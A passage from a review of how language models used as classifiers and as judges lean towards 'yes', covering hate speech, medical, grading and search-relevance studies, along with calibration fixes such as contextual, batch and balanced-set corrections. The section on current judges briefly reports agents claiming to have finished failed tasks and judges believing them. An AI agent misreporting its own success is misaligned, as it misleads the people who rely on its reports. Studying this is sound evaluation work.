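The GPT and Claude models in this study, all from 2024 or earlier, missed more conditions than they wrongly reported. Models of the same family and size can answer very differently. Among the smallest Qwen models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B answered yes to essentially every question, while its successor, Qwen 2 0.5B, answered yes to fewer than 1%.

High sensitivity alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell positive cases from negative ones. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* gives an example from children's wrist X-rays. GPT-4o reported a fracture in 427 of 500 patients who had one, a sensitivity of 85.4%, and in 428 of 500 who did not.

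### Generous scores for patient videos

In some tasks, the positive label is a judgment of quality rather than an accusation or a diagnosis. Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz (2026), in *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus*, tested whether models could pick out videos that inform cancer patients adequately about immunotherapy. Three oncologists and four models scored the transcripts of 90 YouTube videos on four scales for qualities such as reliability and clarity. The researchers then applied a cut-off to each scale and counted a video as adequate if it passed at least three. By the majority of the oncologists, 35 videos were adequate and 55 were not.

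| Model | Inadequate videos passed (of 55) | Specificity (95% interval) | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 6 | 89.1% (78.2–94.9) | 94.3% (81.4–98.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 87.3% (76.0–93.7) | 74.3% (57.9–85.8) |
| MedGemma 27B | 26 | 52.7% (39.8–65.3) | 91.4% (77.6–97.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 21.8% (12.9–34.4) | 91.4% (77.6–97.0) |

ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini identified adequate videos about equally well, but Gemini also labeled most of the inadequate ones adequate. Although the small sample makes the intervals wide, the two models' specificities differ by too much for chance to explain.

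The models gave numerical scores and were never asked whether a video was adequate, so a preference for the word "yes" can't explain the result. Gemini gave higher scores than the oncologists on every scale, by an average of 13 points on one that runs from 16 to 80. Under a stricter rule that required both the models' and the oncologists' scores to meet all four cut-offs, Gemini's specificity rose to 78.8% (67.5–86.9) and its sensitivity was 91.7%. Much of the problem therefore lay in fixed cut-offs that did not suit Gemini's high scores. The prompt may partly explain those scores, because it summarised the scoring rules whereas the oncologists worked from the published forms, but Yaslikaya and colleagues tested only one prompt.

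### What a false positive can mean

When Llama 3.1 70B reports a relationship that an annotator did not, the model may be favouring the positive answer or defining "relationship" too loosely, or the annotator may have missed something. The comparison with human labels counts all three as the same error.

Labelling errors could account for many of the apparent false positives in the pathogen study. A second annotator relabelled 200 of the abstracts and agreed with the original label on only 75% of them. If the two annotators were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a perfect model would appear to wrongly flag about 6% of the abstracts labelled negative. In the most extreme case, where every disagreement was a relationship that the original annotator had missed, that figure would be about 38%. Llama flagged 44%, so labelling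 errors are unlikely to explain all of its false positives, but the study can't show how many they explain.

Llama gave the positive label to 62% of the abstracts and Qwen to 38%. The human labels can't explain this gap, because neither figure depends on them. Human labels are needed only to decide which model is closer to the truth.

The content of some errors suggests their cause. Khalid and colleagues found that models wrongly reported relationships when the pathogen's name contained the disease's name, as with Japanese encephalitis virus and encephalitis. These errors come from misreading the text rather than from a general tendency to say yes. But few studies examine individual errors this closely, and a model with a lenient cut-off is also more likely to answer yes because of a misreading.

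None of these studies reports a reverse-worded question like those in the moral experiments, which would help separate an answer bias from the other causes. Suppose a model flags 60% of harmless posts by answering yes to "Is this post hateful?" If it also flags 56% of them by answering no to "Is this post free of hate?", a bias toward yes accounts for only 2 points, half the difference, and the cause must be mostly the model's concept of hate or the labels. If it flags only 20% with the reversed question, the bias accounts for 20 points, and the model still flags an average of 40% of harmless posts across the two questions. The same test on hateful posts would show whether the model also misses more of them with the reversed question.

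The negative wording may confuse a model, so the test needs more than one phrasing. The test also can't distinguish a model's broad reading of a concept from a disputed label, because in both cases the model should reach the same verdict however the question is worded. To separate the two, several people who have not seen the model's answer need to judge the flagged posts again, using the task's written definition. If they mostly agree with the model, the original labels were too strict. If they agree with one another and reject the model's verdict, the model is applying a different definition or misreading the posts.

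## Comparisons with human labels when models judge answers and search results

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another because human grading is slow and expensive. The grading model, or judge, decides whether an answer is correct or a search result is relevant. "Correct" and "relevant" are the positive labels. The evidence for a bias towards the positive label is stronger for judges than for models used in moderation or medicine, although some current judges lean towards the negative label.

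### Feedback on students' programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The feedback, also written by language models, pointed out mistakes and suggested fixes. The judges labelled each comment valid or invalid. Human experts did the same for comments from six of the feedback models, accepting 5,520 and rejecting 453.

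Most judges recognised more than 96% of valid comments but typically fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It has little effect on overall accuracy because invalid comments are rare. A judge that recognised exactly 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, while a program that always answers "valid" would be right 92% of the time.

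Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge but not clearly better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. These rates give a d' of 1.07 and a criterion c of −0.45. A judge at the two limits would have almost the same d' (1.08) and a c of −1.21.

A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Voting corrects errors when each voter is right more often than wrong, and these judges were usually wrong on invalid comments. If each judge independently rejected 25% of the invalid comments, a majority vote would reject about 4%.

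The judges also tended to miss the same invalid comments. At that rejection rate, about 2% of invalid comments would get past all 14 judges if their errors were independent, but more than a quarter did. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried giving a minority of judges a veto and using regression to correct the counts.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly a model's errors are correlated when it votes several times on which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen 3 judges; at 1, extra votes would be useless. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

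### An earlier model of leniency

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had already tried to put a number on leniency. Their judges compared answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The model of leniency assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊. The error rates follow:

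TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

FPR = (1 − P_c) × P₊

Solving for the two unknowns gives P_c = TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J, and P₊ = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). P₊ is the crossover base rate, at which a classifier's false alarms and misses are equal in number. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these formulas.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | >99% | 34% |
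| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 6% |

Most judges had a P₊ well above 0.5; the exception was JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging. A judge at the two limits in the programming study would have a P_c of 0.21 and a P₊ of 0.95. It would be about as lenient as the older Llama models and much worse at the task.

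P_c and P₊ only restate the two error rates. The same values could come from a judge that applies the criteria when it can and otherwise answers "correct", as the formulas suggest, or from one that consistently applies too low a standard.

GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Llama 3 70B rejected 23.3% of the incomplete answers. A default to "yes" that applied equally to all wrong answers would not produce this difference, so these judges probably applied a looser standard of correctness than the guidelines. On the other hand, some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, often marked the bare replies "Yes" and "Sure" as correct answers to trivia questions, which no reasonable standard would allow.

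### Relevance labels in search

To evaluate a search engine, researchers need to know which of its results are relevant. Human assessors usually grade each query-passage pair from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Grade 1 means that the passage is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and researchers count it as non-relevant when they reduce the grades to yes or no.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on two standard collections, from the TREC 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. The table shows how often the models' yes/no labels were higher or lower than the human ones.

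| Model | Too high, 2019 | Too low, 2019 | Too high, 2020 | Too low, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 22.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 2.8% |

The difference between "too high" and "too low" is the gap between the model's yes-rate and the assessors', which ranges from 8 points for Llama in 2019 to 43 points for Gemma in 2020. On the four-grade scale, 45% to 67% of the labels were too high and 5% to 12% were too low, with an average inflation of 0.46 to 0.90 grades. The models' confidence was of little use for identifying errors. In 2019, Gemma's average probability for its label was 0.989 on false positives and 0.987 on true positives.

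The models did better when they compared two passages with different human grades. They consistently preferred the passage with the lower human grade in only 4% to 10% of pairs, but in another 24% to 45% their choice changed when the passages swapped places, so they often could not tell which was better.

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), Llama 3 8B graded four aspects of relevance separately and then combined them into a final grade. That grade differed from the human one by at least two levels in 1,009 of 4,412 cases, and it was too high in 92.2% of these. This is partly because 73% of the passages had a human grade of 0 or 1, which is too low to be underrated by two levels. But Llama overrated 29% of those passages by at least two levels and underrated only 7% of the others by at least two. When the grades are reduced to yes or no, 60% of Llama's labels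 are yes, compared with 27% of the human assessors' labels.

This leniency hardly affected the ranking of search engines, which correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from human labels. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare systems while greatly overstating how many relevant results each finds.

Larger models also tended to say "relevant" too often, but the excess depended on the prompt. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models with three prompts on a set of passages, 33% of which assessors had judged relevant. Command-R+ labelled 70% to 84% of the passages relevant, and Claude 3 Opus 50% to 71%. GPT-4o was much closer to the assessors' rate, at 32% to 41%. GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant with the basic prompt and 31% with one that also asked for an explanation.

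### What explains the leniency?

When a model's judgment is positive and the human label is negative, the model may have treated shared words as evidence of relevance, the human labels may be too strict or incomplete, the wrong answer may be hard to detect, or the model may be biased toward answering yes.

Alaofi and colleagues found that passages the models wrongly labelled relevant often repeated the query's words. With GPT-4, false positives contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for true negatives and 74% for true positives. Adding query words to random and irrelevant passages strongly influenced the models' labels.

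Yu and colleagues tested the effects of wording and meaning separately by adding one sentence to irrelevant passages. The sentence answered the query without using its words, listed the query's words without answering it, or repeated the query. When the sentence repeated the query, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade. When the sentence answered the query, most models gave a middling grade and rarely the top one. A general preference for positive labels can't explain this difference, because it would not depend on which sentence the researchers added.

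Words shared by the query and the passage can't fully explain the overrating either. Qwen mostly kept its grade of 0 when the added sentence only listed the query's words, yet it overrated more than a fifth of the ordinary passages.

**Strict or incomplete human labels.** Some of the overrating in search probably comes from passages that humans graded 1, which a model may reasonably call relevant if the prompt offers only "relevant" and "non-relevant". When Yu and colleagues had models grade on the four-grade scale and merged the grades afterwards, the models overrated fewer passages than when they answered yes or no directly.

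Disputed labels are a weaker explanation for the results of the other two studies. In the trivia study, individual human judges agreed with the majority on 98.5% of answers. In the programming study, the experts counted even redundant comments as valid, and a fifth of the comments they rejected referred to code that was not in the student's program.

A judge that can't recognise wrong answers will make many mistakes, but difficulty alone doesn't determine their direction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They showed 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, with no reference answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. The judges chose among four verdicts identified by letters and listed in random order, so a preference for a word or position can't explain the results.

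Without an explanation, the judges accepted 58% of the wrong answers and 77% of the correct ones on average. With a short, plausible explanation, they accepted 70% and 87%. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept both wrong and correct answers (the criterion moved by −0.39) but did not clearly change their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones (d').

Difficulty still had a large effect. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to easy questions, which they themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, but only 42% of the wrong answers in the main set. Persuasive explanations lowered the 84% to 77%, so they can mislead a judge even on questions it can usually answer.

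An explanation made the judges more lenient only if it supported the particular answer. Generic filler moved the criterion slightly towards rejection (+0.08), and an explanation taken from another question moved it strongly that way (+0.95). If the judges simply preferred to affirm, any explanation should have had a similar effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. They rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although Luna became more lenient on a second dataset.

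A general tendency to affirm could still contribute to the leniency that the judges showed when there was no explanation. Huang's verdict attachment is such a tendency. Measuring it requires reversing the question, for example to "Is this answer wrong?", which Cai and colleagues did not do.

### Leniency from the judge's own examples

Judges' prompts often include worked examples, which can by themselves bias the judge toward one answer. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B compare answers about videos with reference answers. They kept the answers the same and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. The table shows the results for 200 answers from one dataset. People accepted 113 of these answers. The rates, d' and c are calculated from the published error counts.

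| Examples labelled "yes" | TPR | FPR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 73% | 38% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 63% | 46% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 68% | 38% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 of 4 | 94% | 76% | 0.84 | −1.12 |

The judge accepted about as many answers as people did when its examples were balanced or mostly labeled "no". With mostly "yes" examples it became extremely lenient, but its sensitivity (d') stayed within the range of the other sets. A second dataset gave a similar result. However, only one set of examples had mostly "yes" labels, and it also contained a different mix of questions.

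This matters for the programming study, because its published prompt includes a worked example of a comment classified as valid. The error rates in the table's last row are also close to those of the agreeable judges. But the example is unlikely to explain all of the leniency there, because when Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, labeling it "yes" rather than "no" raised the share of accepted answers by only 5 to 7 points.

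### Current judges

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of AI agents that carry out tasks on computers and phones. Three people labelled each of 1,019 recorded runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Of these runs, 57% were failures. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, particularly when the agent said it had finished. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

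Sun and colleagues found that the judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Plausible explanations have a similar effect, since in both cases the judge reads text supporting the positive label. Social-media posts and medical notes seldom contain arguments for how they should be labeled, so this leniency may not extend to ordinary classification.

Judges given the correct answer show no shared bias toward accepting or rejecting answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions, with the verified answers provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. On 124 items where at least 90% but not all of the judge set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash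 erred only by accepting wrong ones, perhaps partly because it was grading another Gemini model.

The share of errors that were wrong acceptances also depended on the prompt, at 81% with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. However, the reference labels for most items came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, so an error that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

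A model judge can also be stricter than people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grading of GPT-4o's legal answers with human grading, where both had the official answer. The model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which gives a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 3%. Some of the answers it rejected were accurate but incomplete, and people had accepted them. In the trivia study, people rejected incomplete answers and the models accepted them. A judge can therefore look strict or lenient depending on whether the human graders accept incomplete answers.

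## Trials of corrections, and what a standalone classifier needs

Most corrections for answer bias leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores are converted into answers. Some need no data, some need a batch of unlabelled items, and the more dependable ones need human-labelled items.

### Removing the model's preference without labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known method, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use*. They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples in its prompt, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. Their method estimates the combined effect of these biases by replacing the item with a content-free text, such as "N/A", and keeping the rest of the prompt. An unbiased model should then give every answer the same probability. For each real item, the software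 divides each answer's probability by its probability with "N/A" and picks the answer with the larger result.

Suppose "N/A" gets a P(yes) of 0.8 and a real post gets 0.7:

yes: 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

no: 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5

The answer changes from yes to no. If the two results are rescaled to add up to one, the post's new score is about 0.37. The method subtracts the same constant, log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, from every item's log-odds. That is the same as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8, so it can't change the AUROC.

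Without examples in the prompt, the correction raised accuracy on film reviews from 71.6% to 75.8% for the largest GPT-3 model and from 57.2% to 71.4% for the smallest. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 57.8%. Accuracy also depended on the choice of empty text. In one comparison on film reviews, it was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty text and 79.4% with "the man."

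"N/A" is not neutral in every task. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in tasks that compare two texts. If the question is whether a sentence answers a query, contextual calibration replaces both with "N/A", and the model may lean towards yes because they match. On one such task, the method lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. One-sided categories such as hate speech should cause a similar problem. "N/A" is neither praise nor criticism, but it is clearly not hateful, so a good hate-speech classifier might give it a P(yes) of 0.02. The correction would then flag every post that scored above 0.02.

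Zhou and colleagues estimate the preference from real items instead. Their method, batch calibration, averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of unlabelled items and subtracts that average from each item's value. About ten items were enough for good results. Over 13 tasks, with one example per label in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. Contextual calibration gave 62.4% and 77.8% for the same two models.

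The weakness of batch calibration is that a high average can also mean that most of the batch really is positive. Suppose a hypothetical unbiased model gives hateful posts average log-odds of +2 and harmless posts −2, both with a standard deviation of 2, so d' is 2 and the cut-off at zero is halfway between the two averages. The table shows how batch calibration changes this model's results.

| Share of batch that is hateful | Subtracted from log-odds | TPR | FPR |
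|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | +1.6 | 58% | 4% |
| 5% | −1.8 | 97% | 46% |

In the mostly hateful batch, accuracy falls from 84% to 62%. In the batch with 5% hate, which is closer to ordinary moderation, the false positive rate nearly triples and precision falls from 22% to 10%. The method works best when the batch is roughly balanced, and users with unlabelled data often can't tell whether it is.

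A few labels can show when the correction is too strong. Zhou and colleagues tested a version that multiplies the subtracted average by a strength, where 0 means no correction and 1 the full correction. They chose the strength that worked best on labelled items. This raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but its accuracy on one task rose from 75.0% to 83.9%. The full correction lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of the 13 tasks, by 1.6 to 3.0 points.

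### A correction from 100 labelled items

*RBCorr*, from February 2026, avoids uneven batches by using labels to build a balanced one. It averages the log-probability of each answer over about 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers for each correct answer, then subtracts those averages from each answer's log-probability on all other questions. For the invented model above, the averages of +2 and −2 would cancel, so the cut-off would rightly stay where it was.

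The study covered 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Before correction, the models leaned moderately towards "No" on yes/no questions. The study measured bias as the distance between the yes-rate and 50%, so a model that always gives one answer scores 0.5. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two worked examples in the prompt, and the middle columns give accuracy after each correction.

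| Yes/no questions about | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | Balanced set | Bias before | Bias after balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 78.8% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| Short stories | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Properties of things | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Everyday situations | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 0.122 | 0.018 |

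The balanced set removed nearly all the bias, but accuracy rose noticeably only on the first two sets. Accuracy changes slowly near the best cut-off, so removing a moderate bias often raises it only a little. A strong bias lowers accuracy much more. The base version of the same model had a bias of 0.410 and got 59.0% of the story questions right before the correction and 87.9% after it.

All the test sets were balanced. Batch calibration should also do well on balanced data, and the two methods did give similar accuracy. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about skewed data, where labels should help most.

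The corrections rarely worked outside the setting they came from. A borrowed correction counted as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of the target setting's own correction. Corrections from another dataset succeeded in 21.9% of cases, and those from another model in the same family or another prompt format succeeded in 10.4%. This standard is strict where there was little accuracy to gain, but corrections from another model or prompt format also made the bias slightly worse on average.

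### Choosing a cut-off directly

A user who has labelled items and access to the scores can choose a cut-off directly, without estimating the model's bias. The user scores the labelled items, calculates the TPR and FPR at many cut-offs, picks one based on how serious each type of error is, and measures the error rates again on labelled items not used to choose it. For one of Zhao and colleagues' film-review prompts, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%.

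The model's ranking limits the error rates that any cut-off can achieve. For example, models A and B, the invented hate-speech classifiers, both have a d' of 1.39. If 5% of posts are hateful and a moderator wants at least half of the flags to be correct, then under the bell-curve assumptions either model can catch only about 16% of the hateful posts. Catching more at the same precision requires a better ranking, which takes a clearer question, more information about each post, more training or a different model.

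Calibration error does not show which of these problems a model has. In Cacioli's test on factual questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral 7B (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mistral scored 1.97 and Llama 1.39 on a version of d' that allows the two score distributions to have unequal variances. Mistral's advantage may be small, because binning the scores differently lowered its 1.97 to about 1.5.

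Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cannot replace moving the cut-off. For a one-word answer, it divides the log-odds by a constant, so an item that leans towards no still leans towards no. Higher temperatures only make the less likely word come up more often. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 on questions with free-form answers, the accuracy of Llama 3's base version fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

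### Vetoes and regression for lenient judges

A panel of judges also has a cut-off, the number of votes needed to reject an answer. Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to estimate what share of each feedback model's comments on students' programs was valid. The judges accepted most of the invalid comments. The worst single judge's estimates were off by up to 17.6 percentage points, and a majority vote's by up to 14.8. Repairing judgments that were missing or in the wrong format reduced the majority vote's error to 4.8 points.

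The minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It was off by at most 2.8 points. It raised the share of invalid comments caught from 19.2% to 30.9%, and it still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and no threshold could have caught the 26% of invalid comments that every judge accepted.

The veto's estimates had a small error largely because of the comments it was tested on. With those two rates, false acceptances and false rejections cancel when about 94% of comments are valid, and the true share was between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of the six labelled feedback models. If the same panel judged a model whose comments were valid only half the time, its estimate of the valid share would be about 82%.

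The regression method extends the idea of the Rogan–Gladen correction from one classifier to many. It finds the shares of valid comments and the judges' error rates that best fit all 196 pairs of feedback model and judge, while staying close to the known values for feedback models that people have labelled. Without labelled models, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. One labelled model reduced the error to about the veto's level, and five reduced it to 1.2 points. But using five labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average over six tests, whereas the veto's 2.8 is its largest error.

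Using five labelled models also requires about 5,000 labelled comments. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every feedback model, which was badly wrong when Fiedler's judges graded biology answers by two models. The method also produces only corrected totals, so a teacher can't use it to decide which comments to ignore.

### Working without scores

If a model returns only text, the chess-style tournaments of Yoon and colleagues can supply the missing scores. Each item starts with a rating of about 1,000. In each round, the winner of every pair takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

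The researchers tested this on two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether clinical trial abstracts support a claim. AUROC on the two tasks was 0.831 and 0.852 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.928 and 0.883 for GPT-4o-mini. The table compares F1 from direct yes/no answers with F1 at the best cut-off on the ratings.

| Model and task | Direct answers | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, grammar | 0.671 | 0.866 |
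| Llama 3.2 3B, trial claims | 0.502 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o-mini, grammar | 0.895 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trial claims | 0.701 | 0.753 |

The tournament figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best round and the best cut-off on the test items themselves. The gains for Llama are still large, probably because its default cut-off was too strict on one task and far too lenient on the other. Judging from the published figures, when Llama answered directly it accepted only 55% of the grammatical sentences but wrongly accepted about 68% of the unsupported claims. The results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, and each round takes about as much computation as classifying everything once.

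A simpler idea is to tell the model which error is worse. Yoon and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying either that false positives had worse consequences than false negatives, or the reverse. The warning against false positives did not work, as precision fell in three of the four cases and rose by one point in the fourth. The warning against false negatives raised recall on the grammar task, from 55% to 66% for Llama and from 88% to 93% for GPT-4o-mini, but had no effect on the trial claims.

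For GPT-4o-mini, this was roughly a shift of the cut-off, with the implied false positive rate rising from about 18% to 31%. Llama's rate rose from about 18% to 47%, so its discrimination got worse as well. Casanova and colleagues found a similar problem in toxicity detection, where new definitions changed how much a model flagged more than how accurately it flagged. A prompt can change the balance between false positives and false negatives, but a labelled test is needed to measure the direction of the change and any errors it adds.

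### Confidence scores

If a classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, it can keep the confident decisions and pass the rest to a person. In November 2026, Cook and Song compared ways to obtain such a confidence score, using 11 open models and five datasets. The table gives averages for the nine larger models.

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
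| Probability of the whole label | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Asking whether the answer is true, and reading the probability | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Percentage stated after the answer | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Verbal rating stated after the answer | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.569 | 0.254 |

Verbal ratings were the best calibrated but among the weaker methods for detecting errors. The highest mean AUROC was 0.802, for Qwen 3.5 9B with label probabilities adjusted for length. A similar adjustment gave the same model an AUROC of 0.793 and a calibration error of 0.053, so users can get good error detection and good calibration together. Replacing the labels with single letters preserved the AUROC but usually lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

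These AUROC values measure how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, not how well a score separates positives from negatives. The tasks had between 3 and 151 labels, and none was a yes/no question. A model with a strong lean towards yes may be as confident in its false positives as in its true positives, as Gemma 3 4B was when it judged search results. Deferring the uncertain items would then leave most of its false positives in place.

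### Typed decision models

In 2026 several companies released models built for classification. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) calls them typed decision models. Such a model takes a structured description of an item and one or more questions of a fixed type, and returns a probability for every permitted answer. It needs no task-specific training. TypeSafe's Jev accepts yes/no questions, choices among up to 255 options and scales of 2 to 10 levels. Cloudflare's Clef, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1 are models of the same kind.

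Šuppa and Kopčan, who have no ties to these companies, took 24 research papers that each built or used a specialised method for a labelling task. They replaced each method with Jev, gave it the paper's own definitions but no labelled examples, and scored it on the paper's own measure. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match. The 12 included all 8 test sets where the original method had not trained on the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

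Jev did best on tasks with two labels, where it replaced the original on 5 of 6 test sets, but these results are weak evidence about its default yes/no answers. Four of the five come from one paper on factual accuracy and use AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off. On the fifth, the researchers fitted the cut-off on separate labelled data, as the original paper had. LifeTox, which contains safe and unsafe advice, was the only two-label set that depended on Jev's default answers. Jev scored an F1 of 78.4 out of 100 on it, averaged over the two labels, against 96.5 for the trained model.

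On LifeTox, adjusting the cut-off with 400 labelled examples raised Jev's score to 82.6, which closed less than a quarter of the gap to the trained model. Rewriting the questions with the help of labelled examples raised the score to 93.1. In this procedure, a language model proposes many questions about each item, and a simple statistical model learns from the labels how to combine Jev's answers.

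The same pattern held across 13 comparisons in which Jev did worse than the original method, most of them with more than two labels. The table gives the median share of that gap that each approach closed. All but the first approach used 500 labelled examples, plus several hundred more to choose between versions.

| Approach | Gap closed | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, adjusted scores (400 examples) | 23% | $0.04 |
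| Small language model trained on the labels | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Jev, optimised questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on the labels | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

Using more than about 100 labels to adjust the scores gained little, and the remaining errors mostly had another cause. On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan mainly blamed an annotation rule that the label's name does not state. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" includes posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, whereas the annotators applied it to 150. A language model drafted these diagnoses and one of the researchers checked them, so they are informed judgments. Adding the missing rules to the questions improved results by only 2.5 points on average.

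Jev was less accurate than the original method on six test sets. On three of them, it reached the original's accuracy when it answered only items above a confidence threshold, which were 41% to 87% of each set. On the other three, no threshold raised its accuracy enough.

These models can also be biased. Most are ordinary language models with further training. Clef, for example, started as Qwen3.8-27B. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had eight of them pick the better of two answers, then changed details that should not matter. Each model was biased in 3 to 8 of 12 tests, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Well-calibrated models were biased too. The tests do not measure a lean towards yes, because the models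 chose between two answers. However, the paper's advice to test for bias on the task at hand also applies to classification.

### Checks before a model classifies on its own

The first step is to decide how good the classifier has to be, which depends on the expected base rate. Suppose a forum's moderators expect 5% of posts to be hateful, want to catch 80% of those, and need at least half of the flags to be correct. The highest false positive rate they can accept is 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.95, or about 4.2%.

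The forum then needs to measure both error rates on its own posts, labelled by people who follow its own definition. If the model flags 8 of 400 harmless posts, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1% to 4%, just inside the limit. If it catches 80 of 100 hateful posts, the estimated true positive rate is 80%, plus or minus about 8 points. If 5% of posts are hateful, the forum would need to label about 2,000 randomly chosen posts to find 100 hateful ones. A published benchmark is a poor substitute for this sample because the same model can be biased towards yes on one set of items and towards no on another. Two people should label at least part of the sample, because their disagreements limit how precisely anyone can measure the model's errors.

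Asking the reversed question on the same posts helps to separate a pull towards yes from problems with the definition or the labels. With access to the scores, the forum can also remove much of that pull by combining the two questions:

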